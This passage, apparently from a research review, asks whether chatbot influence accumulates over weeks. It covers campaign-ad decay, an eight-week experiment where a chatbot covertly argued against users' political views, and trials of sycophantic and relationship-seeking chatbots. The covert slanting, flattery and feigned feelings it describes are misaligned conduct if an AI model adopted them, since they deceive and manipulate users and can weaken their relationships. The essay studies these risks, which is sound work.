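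These estimates depend on the curve the researchers fit to the data. For the presidential race, different curves gave half-lives from 2 to 11 days. Campaigns also choose where to advertise, so the comparison is not a randomised trial. However, the effect faded even faster in a randomised experiment during Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign. According to the result quoted in Washington Monthly, a week of heavy advertising raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points, but a week later the effect was −0.17 points, or practically nothing.

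The effects of news can last longer. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, randomly assigned Americans to a partisan news item or to something about food, then asked for their opinions immediately and a week later. A video clip from the left-leaning channel MSNBC made people want to break up, on average, 0.49 more large technology companies from a list of nine, and 0.23 more a week later. A clip from the right-leaning Fox News lowered the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 after a week, though the later figure could be due to chance.

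Dividing the later effect by the earlier one gives a rough value of ρ. The table also includes an estimate by Althaus and colleagues, which Hill and colleagues cite, of how long news of casualties in Iraq lowered support for the war. The last column gives 1/(1 − ρ), the height the plateau would reach as a multiple of a single week's effect.

| Message | ρ per week | Plateau, in weeks' worth of effect |
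|---|---|---|
| Ads in lesser races, Hill and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.09 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Presidential ads, Hill and colleagues | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Fox video, Baum and colleagues | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| MSNBC video, Baum and colleagues | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| War casualties, half-life of about 30 days | 0.85 | 6.7 |
| The worked example | 0.95 | 20 |

The values for the videos are very uncertain. In a similar experiment with written articles, one effect of the Fox items had almost vanished after a week, while one effect of the MSNBC items had grown, which would put ρ above 1. Only 38% of the people in that experiment came back for the second survey. Still, most of these values are far below 0.95. With ρ at 0.3 and the same weekly gain of 0.01, the student's shift would level off at 0.014, so two years of exposure would produce a shift only slightly larger than two weeks would.

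### Two speeds of forgetting

A single retention rate doesn't describe the effects of the presidential advertisements very well. With a constant half-life of four days, less than 0.1% of an effect would remain after six weeks, but Hill and colleagues estimated that about 5 to 10% did. They also simulated a race in which households saw one candidate's advertisements twice as often as the opponent's for six weeks. About half of that candidate's gain on election day came from the last week's advertisements, and the rest came from the remaining effects of the previous five weeks'.

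They explain this by describing two ways people form opinions. Most people answer from whatever comes to mind, as in Shrum's account of television viewers, so a message stops mattering once they forget it. A few weigh each message as it arrives and update a running judgement, which can outlast their memory of the message. In the formula, ρ is low for one part of x and high for another.

Even a tiny durable part of each week's gain would eventually make up most of the total shift. Suppose the weekly gain is 0.01, and 95% of it fades, with 30% of what remains carrying over from each week to the next (ρ = 0.3), while the other 5% never fades. After eight weeks the total shift is 0.018, of which the durable part is only 0.004. After 104 weeks the total is 0.066, and about four-fifths of it is durable.

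It therefore matters a great deal how much of the effect of a chatbot's advice lasts. The campaign data may be a poor guide, because people presumably pay more attention to advice they asked for than to advertisements. The effects of newspaper opinion pieces, which are closer to reasoned advice, do seem to last longer. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Coppock and colleagues in which about half of the effect disappeared within ten days and the rest remained after a month.

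A shift can also do harm before it fades. When Hill and colleagues studied actual votes instead of surveys, they found that advertisements from the day before the election had about 28 times as much influence as earlier ones. Opinions that would have faded within days still decided how some people voted. Similarly, a brief shift could be enough for the student to leave engineering, which is harder to undo than a change of opinion. New messages can also keep renewing an effect that fades within days, as happens with habitual television viewing.

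### Repeating a frame

*What a difference a day makes?* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2011) tested the effects of news framing, which resembles a slant. The researchers gave 1,324 people a news article that presented Bulgaria and Romania's entry into the European Union as either an economic opportunity or a risk. Some participants later read a second article with the same framing, some read one with the opposite framing, and the rest read nothing more. The second article came 15 minutes, a day, a week or two weeks after the first.

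A second article with the same framing did not reliably strengthen the effect of the first. Among people who knew more about politics, the effect built up somewhat when the gap between articles was short, but not consistently. If β were constant and the effect faded little, two articles should have had nearly twice the effect of one.

Two changes to the formula could explain the result. If ρ is low, the second article only replaces the part of the first article's effect that has faded. Alternatively, β may drop towards zero once the argument has shifted people's opinions as far as it can. Lecheler and de Vreese had earlier found that a single framed article could still affect opinions two weeks later, which favours the second explanation. Both explanations produce a plateau, so measurements taken only while people are still using the chatbot can't separate them. If fading causes the plateau,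 the shift disappears soon after people stop using the chatbot, but if the argument's effect has reached a ceiling, the shift could remain.

The absence of build-up is also weak evidence, because the experiment had 24 conditions and each group was small. Baum and colleagues had the same problem when they compared one partisan article with two, a week apart. They found no reliable gain from the second, but their margin of error for two Fox articles ran from about −5 to +6 times the effect of one. They would have needed at least 11,000 people to detect the second article's effect, even if it had been as large as the first's.

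### Messages on the other side

The student also hears from people who lean the other way, such as a parent who thinks engineering is worth the trouble. Their messages count as a negative dose, so d becomes the difference between the two sides' doses. In the last week of the 2000 campaign, households in the most contested areas saw about 25 advertisements a day for George W. Bush and 20 for Al Gore. Hill and colleagues estimate that Bush gained 0.64 percentage points from this advertising, because most of it cancelled out.

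Timing affects which of two opposing messages has more influence. If one message shifts a belief by βd and an equally strong opposing message follows a week later, the net shift is ρβd − βd, which favours the later message unless ρ is 1. Lecheler and de Vreese found that opinions followed the most recent article. Readers who got the risk article first and the opportunity article second changed their minds at every interval, while those who got them in the reverse order did so only after a week or two. But the researchers compared each person's opinion before and after the second article, so two articles that cancelled each other out would also have looked like a change of mind.

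Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, found that people motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first framing tended to defend them against the opposing one. For these people, ρ is higher and the opposing dose has less effect. This gives an advantage to whoever reaches them first, which could be the chatbot if the student has never discussed the question with anyone.

Political campaigns also have opponents who watch their advertisements and reply. Nobody else reads the student's evening conversations, so friends and relatives can counter the advice only if the student mentions it.

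### When the shift changes the questions

The feedback loop that Li and colleagues described can be added to the formula. If someone who has begun to doubt engineering asks about leaving more often, the dose depends on the shift itself:

d = d₀ + γx

Here d₀ is the dose the person would get anyway, and γ (gamma) is how much the dose rises with each unit of shift. Putting this into the first formula gives:

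x(t+1) = (ρ + βγ)x(t) + βd₀

The feedback has the same effect as a higher retention rate. In the worked example, a βγ of 0.03 would raise the effective rate from 0.95 to 0.98 and the plateau from 0.20 to 0.50. A βγ of 0.05 would remove the plateau, even though the person still forgets 5% every week. With a retention rate of 0.3, βγ would have to reach 0.7 to remove the plateau, so feedback is mainly a concern where effects already last.

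The feedback can also be negative. A student who has left engineering has little reason to keep asking whether to leave, so γ would turn negative and the shift could fade, though the student would still have left.

Baum and colleagues have some evidence on γ from an experiment about legalising marijuana. Participants read a randomly assigned article and returned a week later, when half of them could choose between Fox, MSNBC and a piece about grocery shopping. The first article had no significant influence on their choice, and only about a third picked the same outlet again, roughly what chance would give if the three options were equally popular. However, one article on marijuana is a weak test, and choosing from three options differs from typing one's own question.

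## Testing weeks of slanted chatbot answers on political views

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, applies the cumulative-exposure model to politics. It argues that small nudges, such as a selective choice of facts, can add up to significant influence. In November 2026, three researchers published an eight-week experiment on a very similar idea.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan in advance.

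Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The contrast looks larger on that question partly because of rounding and partly because a yes-or-no answer changes only when someone switches sides.

This is the most direct test so far of the cumulative-exposure model for political opinion. The slant was also stronger than in the student's case, because the chatbot argued against a view instead of only giving one side slightly more space.

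Even with 3,160 people, 0.034 is hard to tell apart from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with their final ones, adjusting for the earlier answers narrows the margin to about ±0.05. On these assumptions, the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

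### How often one policy comes up

A slant on one policy can affect users only when they bring up that policy. How to interpret the result therefore depends on how many slanted replies people received, and records of ordinary chatbot use suggest it could be very few.

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify users' messages in 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets. Politics came up in 3.9% of them. The share was 18.7% among conversations that users chose to share publicly. It was 3.3% in WildChat, a large collection of ordinary ChatGPT use, and 2.3% among WildChat's North American conversations. None of the datasets is a representative sample of chatbot users.

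These figures are high because Zu counts any contact with public institutions as political, including help with a benefits form. The classifier also made errors, and in a hand-checked sample, 23% of the messages it labelled political were not.

The students in Jain and colleagues' study of sycophancy each made about 90 queries in two weeks, which would be 360 in eight weeks. If every query began a new conversation and the North American rate applied, about eight of the 360 would be political. In WildChat, 18.7% of political conversations concerned policy and legislation, so only one or two of the eight would be about policy of any kind. At that rate, many people would never mention a particular economic policy. The student in the invented example, by contrast, asks about work and friends every evening.

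Zu also found that 64.7% of political messages asked for information or an explanation, while only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued. An explanation can easily be slanted, because the chatbot has to choose what to stress.

An average over all participants could hide a larger effect on a few. Suppose only one participant in ten raised the policy, and the other nine received no slanted replies. An average shift of 0.034 would then mean a shift of 0.34 among those who raised it, almost as much as an open conversation produces. Researchers can check this by comparing people who raised the policy with the modified chatbot to people who raised it with the unmodified one. The comparison is fair because people raise a topic before they get any slanted reply about it, so the two groups should be similar.

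### Why the effect was so small

A low dose is the simplest explanation, but each slanted reply may also have been weak. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Their AI systems typically made about 37. When the researchers limited the systems to human message length and writing speed, the number fell to about 12, and the shift in people's views shrank by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose while helping with something else can't make nearly as many arguments.

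A model's natural lean may have an even weaker effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for a side with models that gave information in their usual way. The instructed models moved people's views, but the natural lean had no detectable effect. The margin of error was narrow enough to exclude the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. That finding doesn't rule out a build-up over hundreds of answers, but each answer would probably contribute very little.

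Secrecy itself is a less likely explanation. In the *Just the Facts* (2026) experiments, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, but leaving out factual evidence did. An open conversation probably works better than covert persuasion because it contains more argument about the topic.

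People may have resisted arguments against their own views, but they can't have held those views very firmly, given the effect of one open conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy stance supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to various groups of human persuaders. Still, a brief counter-argument in an answer about something else may be easier to ignore than a long exchange in which the chatbot responds to each objection.

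If people did receive many slanted replies, the result counts more heavily against the third premise, that effects add up faster than they fade. The later replies may have added almost nothing to the earlier ones. Alternatively, the effect may have been growing steadily but too slowly for eight weeks to show much. At a constant rate, the time needed to match one open conversation would be:

8 weeks × 0.36 / 0.034 ≈ 85 weeks

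That is more than a year and a half. On the yes-or-no question, the rounded figures give 168 weeks. Both calculations assume that the policy keeps coming up at the same rate and that growth is linear, although the evidence on repetition and fading suggests growth would slow. The 0.034 could equally come from a shift that happened in the first week and never grew.

### Strong conversations that partly wear off

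Many experiments have found large effects from a single open conversation, and the effects have grown as models have improved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive on immigration as a video that had worked unusually well in earlier research. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

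Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, the AI systems moved people's views on British policies by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters moved views by 8.3 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

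A chatbot's effect on political views can also be welcome. In one experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month.

When researchers followed participants for longer, most of the effect disappeared. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but neither still had a detectable effect when participants got another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

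*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports a follow-up after one month, and Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five weeks. The table shows how much of the effect remained in each case. The last column gives the constant weekly retention rate that would leave the same share, using the median gap of ten months for most of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations.

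| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of effect left | Equivalent weekly retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% | 0.79–0.82 |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% | 0.89 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 14% | 0.96 |

Here too, the result depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues' 57% comes from an average of three questions on a five-point scale. On a yes-or-no version of one of those questions, support initially rose by about 13 percentage points and was still up by about 5 after five weeks, so only about 38% of the effect remained.

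These rates are far higher than the 0.3 that Hill and colleagues' estimates imply for presidential advertisements, so accumulation is more plausible for chatbots than campaign research would suggest. The highest rate comes from the longest follow-up, as one would expect if part of the effect fades quickly and the rest hardly fades.

These rates of fading still don't lead to a large cumulative effect here. If the effect of slanted replies faded at these rates and the dose stayed the same, the shift of 0.034 would eventually level off between 0.04 and 0.12. If the true effect at eight weeks were at the top of the narrower margin of error, about 0.085, and faded at the slowest of these rates, the plateau would be about 0.3. That would be a substantial change, but still smaller than the immediate effect of one open conversation.

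Continued exposure to a weak slant could eventually shift views more than the open conversation did, provided that enough of the slant's effect lasts. If 14% of the conversation's effect remained after ten months, the shift of 0.36 would have shrunk to 0.05. A slant that kept adding 0.034 every eight weeks, without fading, would pass that level after about 12 weeks.

Nobody has established whether the effects of repeated open conversations accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether such conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect. Chen and colleagues predict that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but their study tested only single conversations.

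### Persuasion outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found almost no sign of AI influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026, which is surprising if AI systems can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

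The election result is weak evidence about chatbots. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. Campaigns also tried conversations by text message, but in one case only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted. Even a large effect on so few people would not show up in an election result. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns used these texts to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

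Tadepalli's explanation is that studies make persuasion easy because participants sign up, pay attention to long messages and tend to trust the source. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and argue that most AI studies examine only the second step. They measured how hard the first step is by advertising through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

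They still estimated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in a survey, while an advertisement would keep only 1% of its survey effect. The experts they consulted had given a median estimate of about 14% for advertisements. With that figure, persuading a voter through advertising would cost about $7 instead of $100, which is much less than with a chatbot.

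A company whose chatbot people already consult every day doesn't have to win their attention, as a campaign that contacts strangers does, so its influence could be much greater than the campaigns' results suggest. Velez and colleagues' experiment is valuable because it comes closer to the company's situation. Their participants used the chatbot for eight weeks, and the effect of covert persuasion was still tiny.

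Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is convincing for a topic that most people rarely bring up, but less so for people who regularly discuss politics with a chatbot, because they bring up the topic themselves and attend to the answers. The modified chatbot gave slanted answers only when the policy came up. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy could give users many more slanted answers, although they would be more likely to notice.

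### Slants the experiment did not cover

The slant in this experiment concerned a single policy, but a broader framing could appear in many more conversations. Suppose a chatbot consistently described problems as something for individuals to solve and rarely mentioned what governments could do. This could affect answers about rent, medical bills or finding a job, which few users would think of as political. People who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot could then still be exposed to the framing often. Each exposure would also be less relevant to any particular policy, so a survey question about the minimum wage, for example, might miss a change in how people explain poverty.

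The participants also already had a view for the chatbot to argue against. Simon thinks people are harder to sway once they have a view. If so, a slant might have more influence on a user hearing about an issue for the first time, with no objections ready. Such a user would also have less to say about the issue and might seldom ask about it.

Slants that agree with the user may be the most common kind, because models can adapt their explanations of policy to a user's politics, but evidence from short conversations suggests that they have little influence. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment with over 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. A chatbot that supported the participant's preferred candidate had little effect, but supporters of Kamala Harris who talked to a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved almost four points towards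 him on a 100-point scale.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes a similar asymmetry in how sure people are of their views. Researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. The weakening conversations reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the strengthening ones increased it.

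As with the stereotyped writing suggestions, people who already agree with the slant can't shift much further toward it, but it could still keep their view from weakening. To detect that, researchers would have to follow people long enough for some of the control group to change their minds.

Attitudes may also be the wrong thing to measure if the concern is what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. A shift of 0.034 in people's views of a policy therefore doesn't show whether eight weeks of slanted answers made them more likely to sign a petition about it.

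## Testing weeks of agreeable and personal chatbot advice

A chatbot can be biased in its manner without arguing for any position. It might agree with people a little too readily or behave more like a friend than a tool, and it can do this in every conversation, whatever the subject. In the eight-week political experiment, many users may have received few slanted replies because the policy seldom came up. Trials of a biased manner don't have this limit, so they better test the effects of steady exposure.

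### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. Lujain Ibrahim also led the position paper that introduced the term "interaction harms".

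Participants chose from 16 personal topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In each, the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, so agreement could do real harm. These topics are close to the student's evening questions about friends. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations. The researchers made the neutral one by having a model remove validating language from its replies. It was probably less warm than the chatbots people normally use, which makes the contrast sharper than one between two ordinary products.

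People who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the agreeable group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

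Participants also rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. Both groups still preferred people, but in the agreeable group the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19).

The satisfaction result is tentative because the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for advice changed. The agreeable chatbot had no detectable effect on how well people felt others understood them, on their intellectual humility, or on whether they rated themselves above the average person. It is also unclear whether the agreeable chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it, because the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys and the satisfaction ratings came from the weeks between.

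Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in how much people blamed the other person after one conversation about a quarrel with an agreeable chatbot. They had tested this as a possible explanation with another 1,099 people. They favour the explanation that people compare how well the chatbot and other people understand them. People in the neutral group felt that others understood them better than the chatbot did by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeable group.

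This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The effect would be similar to that of the AI-generated faces that made real job applicants look worse. But the researchers didn't assign the gap at random, and being dissatisfied with their friends may lead people to rate them as less understanding.

### Effects that persist and effects that grow

The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and lasted for all three weeks. That could sound like accumulation, but an effect that lasts is different from one that grows. A simple version of the statistical model that Ibrahim and colleagues used separates the two:

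y = a + bG + ct + eGt

Here y is a person's rating, t is the time since the first measurement, and G is 1 for the agreeable chatbot and 0 for the neutral one. The coefficient b is the difference between the groups at the start, c is the change over time that both groups share, and e is how much faster the agreeable group changes. If b is 0.3 and e is zero, the effect stays at 0.3. If e has the same sign as b, the effect grows, as expected from the third premise.

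For advice-seeking, b was above zero and there was no sign of growth. This could happen in several ways:

- As with repeated news framing, the effect could fade between conversations and return with each new one, or it could have reached a ceiling after the first few.
- The effect could have built up during the first week. The researchers measured this preference weekly, so people had already had about four conversations by the first measurement.
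- The users may not have changed at all. The weekly question asked about the person's own chatbot, and people may just be more willing to return to a pleasant one.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when people stop using the chatbot, but the trial ended with the last conversation.

A separate experiment suggests that a single conversation can have an effect. Among 592 people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, those with the agreeable version expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand it (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). The three-week trial measured different outcomes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, 12 conversations that each added 0.18 would produce a shift of more than two standard deviations, and no lasting effect in that trial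 was close to that size.

Of the ratings people gave after every conversation, only the rating of how well they felt the chatbot understood them rose over time. It rose in both groups, but faster in the agreeable group than in the neutral one, so the effect of agreeableness on this rating grew. The change didn't carry over to how well people felt others understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off over months or years.

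### Five strengths of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal.

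To control the strength, they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of AI-written replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it. They then trained another list of numbers, the steering vector, to make replies of the first type more likely when added to the activations at one layer, and less likely when subtracted:

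new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. In a preliminary test with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with λ, and the replies stayed coherent.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it with their own requests. When the researchers simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25. But steering also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

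The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

Moderate friendliness sometimes had more effect than extreme friendliness. People found the chatbot most engaging at a λ of about 0.5, and less so at 1. Their attachment to it and their wish for AI companionship in future peaked at about the same strength. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of 0.28, closer to the peak than to the extreme. A tester who looked only for the most extreme replies could therefore miss the strength that influences people most. The result also complicates the idea of dose, since doubling the strength of each exposure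 can reduce its effect.

### Liking less and missing more

The effect on engagement shrank over time. In the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking chatbots (those with λ above zero) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots had fallen by 0.17 points per conversation while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen by 0.19. In the equation above, b is positive and e is negative, which is the opposite of accumulation.

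At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot were sadder by about 6 points on average. Sadness rose in every group, slightly faster with friendlier chatbots, though this difference was barely significant. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose their chatbot permanently rather than for a weekend, so the rise may not show that attachment was building steadily.

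Some effects formed quickly and then stayed the same. Relationship-seeking moved people's view of the chatbot 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", and Kirk and colleagues detected no further change after the first week.

The effect of conversation topic grew most clearly over time. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed politics, and the difference rose from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The difference in comfort with sharing personal information rose from 4 points to 9. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that repeated conversations can have a growing effect. But the effect comes from talking about oneself, and it could occur even with a perfectly balanced chatbot.

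After four weeks, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The chatbot's friendliness had an estimated effect of zero on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Some individuals may still have been at risk. About 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to part from it, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

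People who had used relationship-seeking chatbots also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. This supports the idea of feedback, though it measures only what people said they intended to do. Another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments also supports it, since 54.6% of the 500 people who tried all three styles of chatbot without labels chose to continue with the agreeable one.

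### One conversation compared with twenty

To see whether repetition mattered, Kirk and colleagues had another 1,506 people talk to a chatbot once. In the four-week trial, relationship-seeking chatbots raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points. After a single conversation, the effect was less than 1 point and not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that this change in belief requires repeated interaction.

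However, the single-conversation group answered the question a month after their conversation, while the other group answered it just after the last conversation of their four weeks. A single conversation might have had the same effect, which then faded, so the comparison confounds the number of conversations with how recent they were.

A different measure avoids this problem. At the end of both trials, directly after a conversation, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after four weeks as after one conversation, and the chatbot's friendliness affected the decision only in the four-week trial. This is better evidence that repetition matters, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

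### Changes that every group shares

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The chatbot was given summaries of the previous conversations for one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

Closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 from the first day to the last. People also came to find the chatbot more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made almost no difference to these trends, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute mainly to repeated exposure.

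Repeated exposure is a plausible cause, but the trial can't establish it. Random assignment helps because anything else that happens during the study should affect every group equally, and subtracting one group's change from another's removes it. If closeness rises by 0.6 in a personalised group and by 0.6 in the comparison group, the estimated effect of personalisation is:

0.6 − 0.6 = 0

The shared rise of 0.6 is c in the earlier equation. Every group used a chatbot, so there is no unexposed group whose change could be subtracted from it. The rise could reflect exposure, but people may also answer a questionnaire differently the fifth time, or find some of the daily topics more personal than others. The analysis also left out the 108 people who started but didn't finish all five sessions, some of whom may have been warming to the chatbot less than those who finished. A group that wrote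 about the same topics in a diary would have helped to separate these possibilities.

Trends shared across groups within a trial also differ from trial to trial. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants with agreeable or neutral chatbots felt increasingly understood by them over three weeks. A similar measure fell in every group over Kirk and colleagues' four weeks. Ratings of usefulness rose over Akbulut and colleagues' five days, while ratings of helpfulness stayed roughly flat in the two longer trials. If repeated exposure alone caused these trends, they would probably be more similar.

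A more worrying result is that, after the five days, Akbulut and colleagues' participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. The researchers report that comfort with human advisers fell in the group without personalisation and in the group whose chatbot had memory. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the cause of this decline is also uncertain.

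The differences between groups are more trustworthy. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire were more comfortable asking experts than people whose chatbot wasn't personalised. The amount of personal information people revealed grew faster when their chatbot had memory than it did in the comparison group, by about 0.1 items per session. This is a growing effect of personalisation, but it is small and the researchers class it as exploratory. Memory made several of the models that Jain and colleagues tested more agreeable, and it could matter more with chatbots like those.

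### Heavier use and worse outcomes

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The latest version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

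People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. This is weaker evidence of harm because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as Gu and colleagues point out.

The null result doesn't rule out effects as small as those in the trial of agreement. If the three groups for text and voice were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.20. The conditions also differed in voice and subject, not in slant. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did compare chatbot use with another activity. It assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games daily for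 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With so few people, it could have missed an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations.

### A year later

Very few researchers have followed participants in a chatbot experiment for as long as a year. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 adults a year after they took part in a five-week experiment in 2024. One group had been assigned to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while the other had continued their normal habits. The first group became more attached to the chatbot during the five weeks, but not measurably more dependent on it.

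A year later, the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in problematic use, loneliness or dependence. Problematic use, which a person finds hard to control and which interferes with the rest of their life, was rare. The average score was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint.

This is some evidence against a large lasting effect. But with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the survey had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.54 standard deviations or larger. The people who didn't return were also younger and more impulsive, and more of them had reported a mental health condition.

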